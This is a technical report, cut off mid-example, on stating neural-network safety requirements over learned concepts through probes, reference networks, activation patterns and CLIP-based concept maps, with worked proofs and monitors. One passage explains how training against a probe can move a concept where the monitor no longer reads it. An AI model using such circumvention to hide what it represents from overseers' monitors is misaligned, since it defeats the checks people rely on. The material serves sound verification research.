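# Safety requirements written over a model's learned concepts

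## What is a safety requirement over learned concepts, and why not write it over inputs?

A safety requirement over learned concepts is a rule for a neural network that refers to properties a person can name, such as "the road bends right" or "this request is harmful". Nobody knows how to write such properties as formulas over the network's raw inputs, which are pixels or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Some researchers therefore propose reading these properties, called concepts, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, and writing the rule over those readings.

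The proposal grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system behaves as it should. A proof needs something to prove. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, call this the formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the system should do, and they ask what it would even look like for software that picks out pedestrians. "Requirement" and "specification" mean the same thing here. For a neural network f, a requirement usually has two halves, a condition P on the input (the precondition) and a condition Q on the output (the postcondition):

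for every input x in scope: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

The scope is the set of inputs to which the rule applies, and a proof covers all of them, whereas a test checks only one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verification tools look for a counterexample, an input that meets P but whose output breaks Q, and that the requirement counts as proved once a tool has shown that none exists. These tools check many inputs at once. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, computes bounds on what each layer can produce over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

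Writing requirements over inputs works well when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from others. Its inputs are distances, speeds and angles, and it scores each manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and the aircraft being steered is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. Every quantity in this requirement is a network input or output, so the verifier has access to it.

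### Requirements over pixels

An image classifier's inputs are pixels rather than named quantities such as distance. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST data set has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The usual requirement for such a network is local robustness around a given image c. The precondition admits every image x in which each pixel is within 0.1 of the same pixel in c, and the postcondition requires that x get the same label as c. Infinitely many images meet the precondition, including slightly brighter or darker copies of c and copies with faint noise. The rule needs no definition of a 7, because a person has already labelled c a 7 and the rule extends that label to nearby images.

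Local robustness has become the standard property in the field. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) observes that research still centres on it because, for images and text, it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should actually do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses a digit classifier, one image and a radius as its example of a competition problem, and still describes neural network verification as an open problem. Robustness is also clumsy to encode. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that its one-line formula takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard file format. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a proper grammar and supports several networks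 at once, but it still doesn't provide a formula for a concept such as a bend in the road.

That example comes from *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, in which Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The steering condition is easy to write as an inequality on the output, but they call the road condition "practically impossible" to express as constraints on the input. A bend is a relation among thousands of pixels, and images of the same bend at dusk, in rain or half hidden by a lorry have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. A formula that sorted all of them correctly would itself be a road-recognition program. Similarly, Bollig (2026) notes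 in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network to tell dogs from cats.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) takes this to hold for any task that imitates human perception, and discusses two ways round it. One is to require that the whole vehicle, while moving, stay above some minimum distance from the nearest obstacle. This is precise but isn't a requirement on the network, though engineers can use it to guide their search for the network's failures. The other is to describe scenes by meaningful parameters, such as the road's shape, including any bend, and the positions of cars and pedestrians, then render images from those parameters and require similar outputs for similar scenes. But real camera frames don't come with these parameters, and Seshia and colleagues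 called the work in this direction very preliminary.

### Why neighbourhoods of known images miss new ones

One way to write a requirement over inputs is to collect thousands of photographs of right-hand bends and require correct behaviour in a small neighbourhood of each. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification" and argue that it leaves out most of the inputs a network will encounter.

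The argument measures the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image is much more than 0.2 away. An adversarial example, an image altered so that the network errs, lies only 0.2 from that training image, and the network labels it 8. Any neighbourhood that a verifier can certify around the training image must therefore stop short of 0.2. Even if someone certified the neighbourhoods of every training image, this ordinary 1 would lie outside all of them.

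This case is not unusual. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every two MNIST images with the same label. In each class, even the closest pair was clearly more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius in the 2021 competition, so a neighbourhood of that radius around a known digit contains no other real example of the digit. Neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the test images, whereas a requirement written over which neurons are active covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1.

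A more robust network would have its adversarial examples further out and allow larger neighbourhoods, but only up to a point. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so a uniformly mid-grey square is within 0.5 of every possible image. A radius of 0.5 around a 1 and around a 7 would require the network to give the same grey square both labels, which is impossible. Yet two handwritten 1s can differ by nearly the full range if a single pixel is ink in one and paper in the other. The problem is that distance in pixels does not match the differences a person sees. Cordeiro and colleagues make the more general point that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the realistic inputs, and small regions around the training data are a stand-in for one. These regions are still the right tool for checking whether a slight disturbance can flip a label, but they cannot express a condition such as "the road bends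 right".

### Reading a concept from inside the network

Geng and colleagues conclude that requirements should build on what the network has learned. That takes a few definitions.

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Choosing one layer divides the network into an encoder, which turns the input into that layer's activation, and a head, which turns the activation into the output. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, describe the encoder as translating pixels into higher-level features and the head as making decisions based on those features. If the encoder has already computed the road's direction, a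 requirement can refer to that result in the activation.

A probe is a small classifier that does the picking up. In its linear form, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, and many others use, it computes

q(z) = v·z + b

where z is the activation, v is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. A reading above zero means that the concept is present. The vector v is the concept direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, obtained such directions by collecting example images of a concept, say stripes, along with random images, training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and taking the vector at right angles to the boundary. A still simpler recipe is the difference of means: average the activations with the concept, average those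 without it, and subtract.

For example, a tiny network from Bollig's lecture notes takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger. Its encoder computes x₁ − x₂, x₂, and −x₂, then sets any negative values to zero. Its head adds the first two results and subtracts the third. For the input (5, 3), the activation is (2, 3, 0) and the output is 5.

Here the concept is "the first number is larger", and the probe is built from four examples, two with the concept and two without. The average activation is (3, 4, 0) with the concept and (0, 5, 0) without it, so the difference of means is v = (3, −1, 0). Placing the threshold halfway between the two averages gives b = 0. The input in the last row of the table is not one of these four examples.

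| Input | Activation | First number larger? | Probe reading | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (2, 3, 0) | yes | 3 | 5 |
| (9, 5) | (4, 5, 0) | yes | 7 | 9 |
| (1, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | no | −4 | 4 |
| (2, 6) | (0, 6, 0) | no | −6 | 6 |
| (9, 8) | (1, 8, 0) | yes | −5 | 9 |

The probe is right on all four examples but wrong on the fifth input, which the network answers correctly. The second number happened to be smaller, on average, in the examples with the concept, so the probe's direction reflects that difference too. A probe with direction (1, 0, 0) would have been right every time, but the four examples give no basis for choosing between the two probes. Fel and colleagues state that the difference of means gives the direction along which activations change with the concept only if the examples hold other factors fixed, which these examples do not.

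A probe or something like it for each concept gives us a function that assigns every concept a numerical strength for every input. Mangal and colleagues call this function a concept representation map, or concept map. Requirements can then use everyday words. One of theirs is that if a classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than the concept "ears". Whether a network satisfies that rule depends on the network, the scope and the concept map, and changing the map changes what the rule means.

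### Proving, monitoring and training

People want such requirements for three different jobs, and the jobs put different demands on the probe.

The most ambitious way to check such a requirement is to prove it. Since the probe and the head both take the activation as input, a verifier can ignore the pixels and the encoder and check whether any activation in scope makes the probe report the concept while the head produces a forbidden output. In the toy network, suppose the rule is that the output must exceed the second number whenever the first number is larger, and the scope is non-negative inputs. The third entry of the activation is then always zero, and the output is z₁ + z₂. If the probe's reading 3z₁ − z₂ is positive, z₁ must be positive, so the output exceeds z₂, which is the second number. This short argument proves the rule for infinitely many inputs. It does not cover (9, 8), where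 the first number is larger but the probe fails to report it, and nothing in the proof shows this. Cheng and colleagues proved properties of the Audi network this way, but they had to assume that their learned detector for bends judges every possible image correctly.

Monitoring requires less than a proof because it covers only the inputs that arrive. A monitor computes the reading for each one and raises an alarm when the rule is broken. Monitoring can also support a proof. Cheng and colleagues proved their results only for activations within the range produced by the training data, so they propose a monitor that warns when an activation during use falls outside that range.

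The third job is training. Seshia and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that requirements could feed back into training. In the version of Fel and colleagues, the training process minimises

L = R + λω

where R is the ordinary task loss, ω measures how badly the model violates the requirement, and λ sets how much that counts. A finite λ makes violations costly without ruling them out, so training of this kind ends in a tendency and gives no guarantee.

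Fel and colleagues distinguish two sorts of rule. An expression requirement limits which concepts may be present in a model's outputs or activations. For example, a chatbot should not produce harmful text. A reliance requirement limits which concepts may influence a decision. For example, a program that screens résumés may register an applicant's gender but must not score by it. The two requirements can differ for the same concept, since a model has to recognise a harmful request, and rely on that recognition, to refuse it. Reliance is also harder to judge from outside, because a reader can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a model may never use a concept that a probe can decode, so a successful probe does not establish reliance. For a head that only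 takes a weighted sum, with weights w, there is an exact criterion: the output is independent of the concept direction v when w·v = 0.

Each of these jobs depends on the probe, which raises two questions for the rest of this report. The first is whether the probe measures what its name describes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that when a requirement contains a neural network, the guarantee is only as good as that network, and the same is true of a probe. A label such as "harmful" or "bends right" describes what someone hoped to capture with a set of examples, but the probe may measure something else, as the toy probe named "the first number is larger" did.

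A probe may lose its meaning when a model is trained against it, because training changes the activations that the probe reads. The penalty falls if the model gives up the concept, but it also falls if the concept moves to where the probe no longer picks it up, which Fel and colleagues call circumvention. They prefer that word to "obfuscation" because it doesn't imply intent, and training just makes whatever changes lower the loss. Suppose that training exchanged the first and third entries of the toy network's activation and adjusted the head to match. Every output would stay the same, but the good probe, with direction (1, 0, 0), would read zero for every pair of positive numbers.

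## What can stand for a concept in a formal requirement?

A formal requirement must replace a phrase like "the road bends right" with something exact. Cheng and colleagues used a trained probe for this, and their work on the Audi network is an early example of the whole procedure, from labelled images to a proof. The network performs direct perception, which means it outputs a suggested next waypoint for the car without first listing the lanes and vehicles in view. It runs as a standby system.

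### A probe on a late layer

People first label images by whether the road bends strongly to the right. A probe then learns to reproduce those labels from the activations of a layer close to the output. The probe is a small neural network rather than a single direction, and it must classify every training image correctly. The verifier then searches for an activation that the probe classifies as a strong right bend but for which the head produces a forbidden output, here steering strongly to the left.

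A short lemma shows why the verifier can ignore the earlier layers, and with them the pixels, which often number in the millions. Write z for an activation at the chosen layer, h(z) = 1 when the probe answers yes, and g(z) for the output that the head computes from z. Then:

if no z gives both h(z) = 1 and a forbidden g(z), no image for which the probe answers yes can lead to a forbidden output.

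The proof is that every image produces some activation at that layer, so a search through all activations covers every image. But to conclude that the road bends right when the probe outputs "yes", one must still assume that the probe is perfect.

The lemma works in one direction only, because the search may find a bad activation that no image produces. For example, when the toy network that outputs the larger of two numbers is given only non-negative inputs, it obviously satisfies the requirement that its output never be negative when the first number is larger. Yet a search through all activations finds (1, 0, 5), for which the probe with direction (3, −1, 0) reads 3 and the head outputs −4. No allowed input produces that activation, because non-negative numbers always make its third entry zero.

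A tighter search needs limits on z. One option is to compute what each neuron can produce over every image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. According to Cheng and colleagues, this always leads to counterexamples that look nothing like camera images, such as images without texture, and experts reject them. So they use the range of values each neuron took in training, with a monitor to check that values stay within it. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, that interval becomes its limit. Separate intervals for each neuron were often too loose, so in some cases the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

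In the toy network, the activations of the four examples used to build the probe have first entries from 0 to 4, second entries from 3 to 6, and third entries of 0. The output is at least 3 within those limits, which proves the requirement. The monitor also raises an alarm for the input (9, 8), which the probe misreads, because the second entry of its activation is 8. But it raises no alarm for (6, 5), whose activation, (1, 5, 0), lies within every limit. The probe misreads this input too, giving −2 although the first number is larger. A range monitor detects only unfamiliar activations, so it can miss a probe's errors on familiar ones.

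Cheng and colleagues used images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, taken in varying weather and from different lanes. They proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right, provided that activations stay within the training limits and the probe is correct. They could not prove the stricter property that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend. They suspected that the network really does break this rule, though a proof can also fail because the limits still admit activations that no image produces.

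Some concepts could not be read from the network's late layers. A probe for traffic in adjacent lanes did about as well as a coin toss. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the theory of the information bottleneck, by which a network that reduces an image to a few numbers discards whatever those numbers don't depend on. Using a late layer therefore keeps the proof small but limits it to the concepts that remain there. An earlier layer might still contain information about the traffic, but the verifier would have more layers to analyse. The probe's failure is also a warning about the network. If the late layers really carry no trace of a car in the next lane, the network's suggestion cannot take that car into account, and Cheng and colleagues thought it should be possible to construct a counterexample.

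### What a guarantee of 1 − γ covers

No probe is right about every image, so Cheng and colleagues also work out how much assurance the proof gives when the probe errs. They divide all images into four groups and assign each group a probability.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers yes | α | β |
| Probe answers no | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

False alarms, which occur with probability β, don't weaken the guarantee. The proof covers every image for which the probe reports a right-hand bend, including these, though verification may be harder because the rule must also be proved for images that don't need it. The rule doesn't apply to images with no bend and no alarm. But the proof also leaves out images in which the road does bend right and the probe misses it. These occur with probability γ, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues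 also require the network to behave safely on any right-hand bend in the training data that the probe misses, which engineers can check by running those images through the network.

Suppose that 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the probe detects 97% of those bends. Then γ = 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, and the guarantee is 99.7%. That figure is a share of all images, including the 90% that meet the requirement automatically because they show no right-hand bend. The requirement applies only to images with a right-hand bend, and the proof does not cover 3% of those. In a batch of 10,000 images, that is 30 of the 1,000 with a right-hand bend.

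This figure makes the proof look better as the condition gets rarer. If one image in a thousand shows a child on the road, a probe that never outputs yes has γ = 0.001. The proof of "if there is a child on the road, brake" is then trivial, because no activation makes the probe output yes. It comes with a 99.9% guarantee but covers none of the images with a child. Dividing γ by how often the condition holds gives a more useful number, the share of relevant cases the proof leaves out.

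Even that number is an average. Engineers have to estimate γ from labelled images, and the estimate applies only while the car encounters a similar mix. If the probe fails mainly at dusk, for example, the uncovered share is well above 3% for someone who drives home then.

### A second network as the definition

A probe that reads a network's own activations shares that network's blind spots. If the encoder turns a snow-covered bend into the activation of a straight road, the probe and the head go wrong together, and the proof remains formally valid. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defining the concept with a separate network instead. Their example is a car that must slow down at stop signs. Let f be the network that drives and g a reference network (they say "specification network") that does nothing except recognise stop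 signs. The requirement becomes:

for every image x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

How independent g is of f depends on how g is built. Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train g on different data from f to avoid systematic errors, and they would prefer that it have a different architecture too. They imagine public collections of such networks, or official reference networks from regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV. With an official reference, an institution would decide what counts as a stop sign, and a manufacturer could not pick whichever probe made its network look good.

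Since f and g both start from the pixels, the verifier can't use the shortcut through a late layer and has to analyse both networks in full. Xie and colleagues did this by extending Marabou, a widely used verifier that turns each neuron into a constraint and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Their networks were tiny. For the simplest rule on handwritten digits, f and g each had three hidden layers of ten neurons, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 × 16 pixels.

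Xie and colleagues posed 2,200 verification tasks. One rule required f to output a class whenever g recognised it. For digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. For traffic signs, it proved the rule every time, which they attribute to the low resolution. The counterexamples are unsurprising, since nobody had trained the networks to meet the rules. The proofs need careful interpretation, because the rule would also hold if g never recognised a sign. Before relying on them, one would want to check that g recognises real signs.

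A reference network can also stand for "realistic image", the condition that Cheng and colleagues approximated with training limits. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small rebuilding error can count as a sign of realism. When they searched for digits that a network classified with low confidence, the counterexamples were often random noise without this condition, while the examples they showed with it were much closer to the original data.

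For a long time, the field's standard file format, VNN-LIB, could not express rules of this kind. Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it could refer to only one network at a time and could not state properties of hidden neurons, which excluded both reference networks and probes. People worked around this by merging networks into a single file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues observe in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that people were then no longer verifying the file they deployed.

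The 2026 version removes both limits. A query can include several networks, and it can name and constrain the values at a hidden layer. The stop-sign rule becomes a query with two networks whose inputs are equal, where g outputs yes and f outputs something other than "decelerate". The query is long because constraints apply to single numbers, so the equality of two images must be written pixel by pixel. A linear probe is easier to express because its reading, v·z + b, is a sum of products, which the format allows over hidden values. The query then needs no second network.

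Roy and colleagues also address rounding. Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but hardware rounds, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. In the new format, a verifier may make this simplification only if the person writing the query explicitly permits it.

### Rules that join several concepts

The rules so far have one condition each, but much of what people know about a scene relates several concepts. For instance, heads and limbs belong to people. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) turned this fact into a check on object detectors, networks that find the people and things in a photograph.

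One method attaches small linear probes to the inner layers of a trained detector, one each for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, and leaves the detector unchanged. Each probe produces a map of the image, with a value between 0 and 1 at every position that gives its confidence that the body part is there. The rule then requires that every pixel belonging to a body part also belong to a person the detector has found.

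Ordinary logic needs a yes or no at each pixel, so the confidences have to be thresholded, while fuzzy logic can use them directly. In one version that Schwalbe and colleagues tested, "a and b" is a·b, "not a" is 1 − a, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + a·b. Suppose the arm probe gives 0.9 at some pixel and the detector gives 0.2 for a person. The rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the alarm value is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. If the confidences are 0.45 and 0.05, the alarm value is still 0.43, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have turned the 0.45 into "no arm" and raised no alarm. The calculation assumes calibrated confidences, meaning that a probe is right about 90% of the time when it gives 0.9. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated the probes and gained a little accuracy.

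They tested the monitor on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, to see whether a broken rule indicates that the detector missed a person. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random faulty image above a random sound one, where 0.5 is guessing. Over whole images, the monitor reached 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet. With ordinary logic and the same calibrated probes, it reached 0.62 and 0.68. At one setting for EfficientDet, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the monitor may catch only about a tenth of the faulty images. The signal is weak but useful for a single rule that needs no labels at run time.

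The probes were rough. On Mask R-CNN, the best probe, for eyes, marked an area whose overlap with the true area was 44% of the two areas combined. For wrists, the figure was 18%. Schwalbe and colleagues also inspected the lowest-scoring images by hand and found that EfficientDet tended to miss people whose faces were slightly covered, while Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets. They warn that a rule about limbs contains assumptions about anatomy, so a safety guarantee based on it may be unfair to people whose bodies don't fit those assumptions.

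A monitor of this kind can catch a bad image only when one comes along. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for bad images instead. For the rule that red and octagonal implies stop sign, the search starts from a known image and looks for a slightly altered one in which the probes still detect red and octagonal but the network no longer classifies it as a stop sign. An ordinary robustness search would count any loss of the stop sign label as a failure. Because this search also requires the rule's conditions to hold, the outputs it counts as failures are a subset of those. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect such failures to be few and worth retraining on, but their short position paper has no experiments yet.

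A search can refute a requirement but can't prove one, because a search that finds no violation may simply have been too weak. Its findings can also be ambiguous. Suppose the alteration turns the sign grey and the network drops the label "stop sign", but the probe for red still detects red. The rule is broken, but the probe is at fault. Dankworth and Schwalbe add that retraining the network on what the search finds may accidentally destroy the concept readings, in which case the probes would need retraining too.

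### Regions learned from data

A requirement can also describe a region of inputs by what they have in common inside the network, without a separate probe. Geng and colleagues used this approach to write the requirement that covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1. They treat each neuron as active if its output is above zero and inactive otherwise. A neural activation pattern lists which neurons must be active and which must be inactive, and leaves the rest free.

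To find the pattern for a digit, they run all its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is active. A neuron joins the first list if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and the second if it is active for at most 1 − δ. With δ = 1, only neurons that behave the same way for every training image get in. A lower δ lets in more neurons, which makes the pattern stricter, and fewer images follow it. These are the counts for the digit 1:

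| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it (of 8,865) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels as 1 every input that follows the pattern for that digit, however far the input is from any known image. It also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. However, this pattern for the digit 1 leaves out 16% of the 1s. The looser patterns at δ = 1 fail the second test. The one for the digit 1 covers nearly all the 1s but is too loose to prove much about. Even when Geng and colleagues confined the search to a neighbourhood of one image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels. Stricter patterns are also easier to verify because they fix whether more neurons are active, and a ReLU is linear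 once that is known.

The proof connects a pattern inside the network to the network's own label. It doesn't establish that images with this pattern show a 1. The evidence for that comes from ordinary testing, which gave the count in the table of 959 images to none.

Photographs were harder than digits for Geng and colleagues, who found no usable pattern at δ = 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They combined looser agreement (δ = 0.9) with the older neighbourhoods around known images. With a radius ten times the usual one, they could rule out one particular wrong label for three of seven images.

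Many neurons in these patterns are unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, drop one neuron at a time from the pattern, rerun the verifier, and leave the neuron out if the proof still succeeds. They tested this on the aircraft collision-avoidance network, using the set of situations where the right advice is a weak left turn. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4% of that set. A pattern learned from the whole set covered 26%, and dropping the unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%. For VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, they could estimate which neurons matter, but a formal proof was still impractical.

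Generative models, which produce images, offer regions that people can inspect, whereas nobody can tell what a list of active neurons means by looking at it. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio) uses a model that describes each image by a list of numbers, called latent variables, and can redraw the image from them. Training on labelled examples can tie one of these variables to one property, such as the angle from which the picture shows an object. The requirement is then that the network being verified give the same answer as that variable moves through a range. Another version follows a straight line between the latent variables of two images, such as the same face in two poses.

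Earlier work put the generative model in front of the network and verified the two together. This is slow, and it tests the network on redrawn images, which may be blurrier or less varied than real ones. Hanspal and Lomuscio instead attach the generative model to a middle layer of the network, through a component that can also run in reverse. A range of latent variables then maps directly to a set of activations, and the verifier only has to analyse the reversed component and the network's last layers. This saves time for the same reason as in the lemma about late layers.

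On 100 queries about changes of head pose, posed for a network that classifies faces by gender, the older approach proved 61 or 64 with simple redrawing models and none with a deep one. The new approach proved between 88 and 99, depending on the layer, and took at most a few seconds for each. On traffic signs seen at different angles, it proved 96 of 100 for ResNet-18, a far larger network than Xie and colleagues could handle. When all the latent variables varied at once, however, it succeeded on fewer than 10% of queries, and only within a very small radius.

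A range of latent variables is not guaranteed to contain every head pose, or to contain only head poses. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge this and recommend the method for changes that are hard to define mathematically. Translating latent variables back into pictures is also imperfect. When they did this with the counterexamples for faces, only 34% still made the network change its answer, although a short search nearby always found a picture that did.

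### Who supplies the meaning

Each of these methods uses someone's examples to define a term in the requirement, and the proof or check depends on an assumption about how far those examples generalize.

| What stands for the concept | Who supplies the meaning | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a late layer (Cheng and colleagues) | People who label images for the concept | The probe is right about new images, and activations stay within the training limits |
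| Reference network (Xie and colleagues) | Whoever trains or certifies it | It is right about new images and doesn't share the tested network's errors |
| Probes joined by fuzzy logic (Schwalbe and colleagues) | People who mark body parts, and whoever writes the rule | Confidences are calibrated, and the rule is true of the world |
| Search for broken rules (Dankworth and Schwalbe) | People who label each concept, and whoever writes the rule | Probes keep their meaning on altered images |
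| Activation pattern (Geng and colleagues) | The class labels of the training images | Only images of that class follow the pattern |
| Latent variables (Hanspal and Lomuscio) | A generative model and labelled variations | The chosen range contains the variations that matter |

All of them except the reference network use the tested network's own activations to help define the test. Hanspal and Lomuscio raise this as an objection to their own method. They reply that one can regard the early layers as part of an independent encoder that happens to share its weights with the network. They also point out that if two versions of an image produce the same activation, the network must give both the same answer, as their requirement specifies.

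That reply is sound for requirements like theirs, where the output must not change, so shared early layers are harmless there. It fails for the Audi requirement, where the output has to depend on the concept. If a snow-covered bend and a straight road produce the same activation, the network outputs the same waypoint for both, and the probe detects no bend in either, so the requirement never applies to the bend. Shared early layers are therefore risky when the aim is to show that a network responds to something.

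A reference network avoids this problem, but using one has so far limited proofs to networks with a few dozen neurons. It may also not avoid the problem entirely, since two networks trained on similar pictures can fail on the same unusual ones. Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer probes, partly because probes need much less training than a reference network. But probes still need labelled examples for every new concept. Mangal and colleagues try to avoid that labelling by taking the concepts from a vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text.

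## Can a requirement be stated in everyday words and then proved?

Mangal and colleagues designed a small formal language, Con_spec, for rules about image classifiers that use words such as "wheels" and "metallic". The words get their meaning from CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model. A solver then looks for a counterexample, which takes seconds. It can prove some of the rules, but only over small sets of activations, and it is hard to say which real images those sets cover.

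### Writing a rule

Con_spec has two basic statements. The statement con₁ > con₂ means that one concept is more strongly present in the image than another, and predict(c) means that the classifier's answer is class c. "And", "or" and "not" join these into longer rules. They also give "if A then B", which is the same as "not A, or B". The earlier rule about trucks becomes

if predict(truck), then wheels > ears

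Mangal and colleagues call such rules formal explanations, because they are meant to show that the model answers "truck" for the right reasons. The rules don't fully show this, because wheels could outscore ears in every picture of a truck even if the head used neither concept. The rule is therefore not a reliance requirement.

Rules can also run from concepts to the answer, as the Audi requirement did. Such rules need a way to state that a concept is present. In Con_spec, a concept is present if it is stronger than every other concept in the vocabulary, with no threshold to pass. Mangal and colleagues give the example that if an image contains metallic and wheels but not ears, the answer must be truck or car. Taken literally, the definition makes this rule trivially true, because metallic would have to be stronger than wheels and wheels stronger than metallic, so no image could meet the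 condition. In practice, they compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image, so someone has to decide beforehand which ones those are.

A rule can cover every possible input, a region of the input space, or only a set of test images. Checking a rule on only test images is ordinary testing.

### Taking the meaning of a word from CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. In the version used here, each produces a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction, which one measures by the cosine:

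cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

To get a vector for "metallic", Mangal and colleagues put the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and average the text embeddings. They average because each wording gives a slightly different vector.

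The classifier's activations are not in CLIP's space, so a translation is needed. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a single linear layer translates surprisingly well from one vision model's representation of an image to another's. The translation is an affine map,

r(z) = Mz + d

where z is the classifier's activation. One chooses the matrix M and the vector d so that, over a set of training images, r(z) comes as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. The strength of a concept in an image is then cos(r(z), t), where t is the concept's average text vector. The fitting needs images but no labels, and adding a concept only takes typing its name. The method remains in use: *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same kind of map to describe in words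 what a classifier's decision depended on.

One could also read the concepts from CLIP's own embedding of the image, without any translation. CLIP would then be a reference network, like the stop-sign recogniser of Xie and colleagues. The verifier would have to analyse CLIP's large image encoder as well as the whole classifier.

### Why the proof needs only the head

With the affine map, the verifier can ignore both encoders. Mangal and colleagues prove that, for any rule in Con_spec:

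the classifier satisfies the rule on every image in scope if and only if the head satisfies it on every activation that those images produce.

The answer and the concept strengths depend on the image only through its activation, so each basic statement is true of an image exactly when it is true of the activation. The same holds for statements joined with "and", "or" and "not".

The lemma of Cheng and colleagues held in only one direction, because their search included activations that no image produces. This theorem holds in both directions because it refers to exactly the activations that the images in scope produce. Nobody has a formula for that set, so in practice the verifier gets a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and the equivalence no longer holds.

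What remains is an easy problem, because the head of this classifier is a single linear layer. Each of the ten class scores is a weighted sum of the activation's 512 numbers plus a constant, so "the answer is truck" amounts to nine linear inequalities. The cosine is not linear, since it divides by the length of r(z). But both sides of "wheels > ears" divide by the same length, which cancels:

r(z)·t₁/‖t₁‖ > r(z)·t₂/‖t₂‖

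Here t₁ is the vector for wheels and t₂ is the vector for ears. Both sides are now linear in z, and the limits of the box are linear too, so a linear program can search for a counterexample by maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Mangal and colleagues maximise the violation ε, the amount by which the right side exceeds the left. If the largest ε is negative, the rule holds throughout the box.

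This works because the rule compares two concepts. If the rule instead required the cosine for wheels to exceed 0.4, the length of r(z) would not cancel, and the problem would no longer be linear.

### A small example

Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1. The head answers "truck" when w₁ is at least w₂. Wheels have strength w₁, and ears have strength 0.8w₂ + 0.1. The rule is again that "truck" implies wheels above ears, so the violation is

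ε = 0.8w₂ + 0.1 − w₁.

The activations for which the head answers "truck" form a triangle. A linear quantity reaches its maximum over a triangle at one of the corners, so checking those three points is enough. The table shows this check for the whole square and for a smaller square in which both numbers are at least 0.6.

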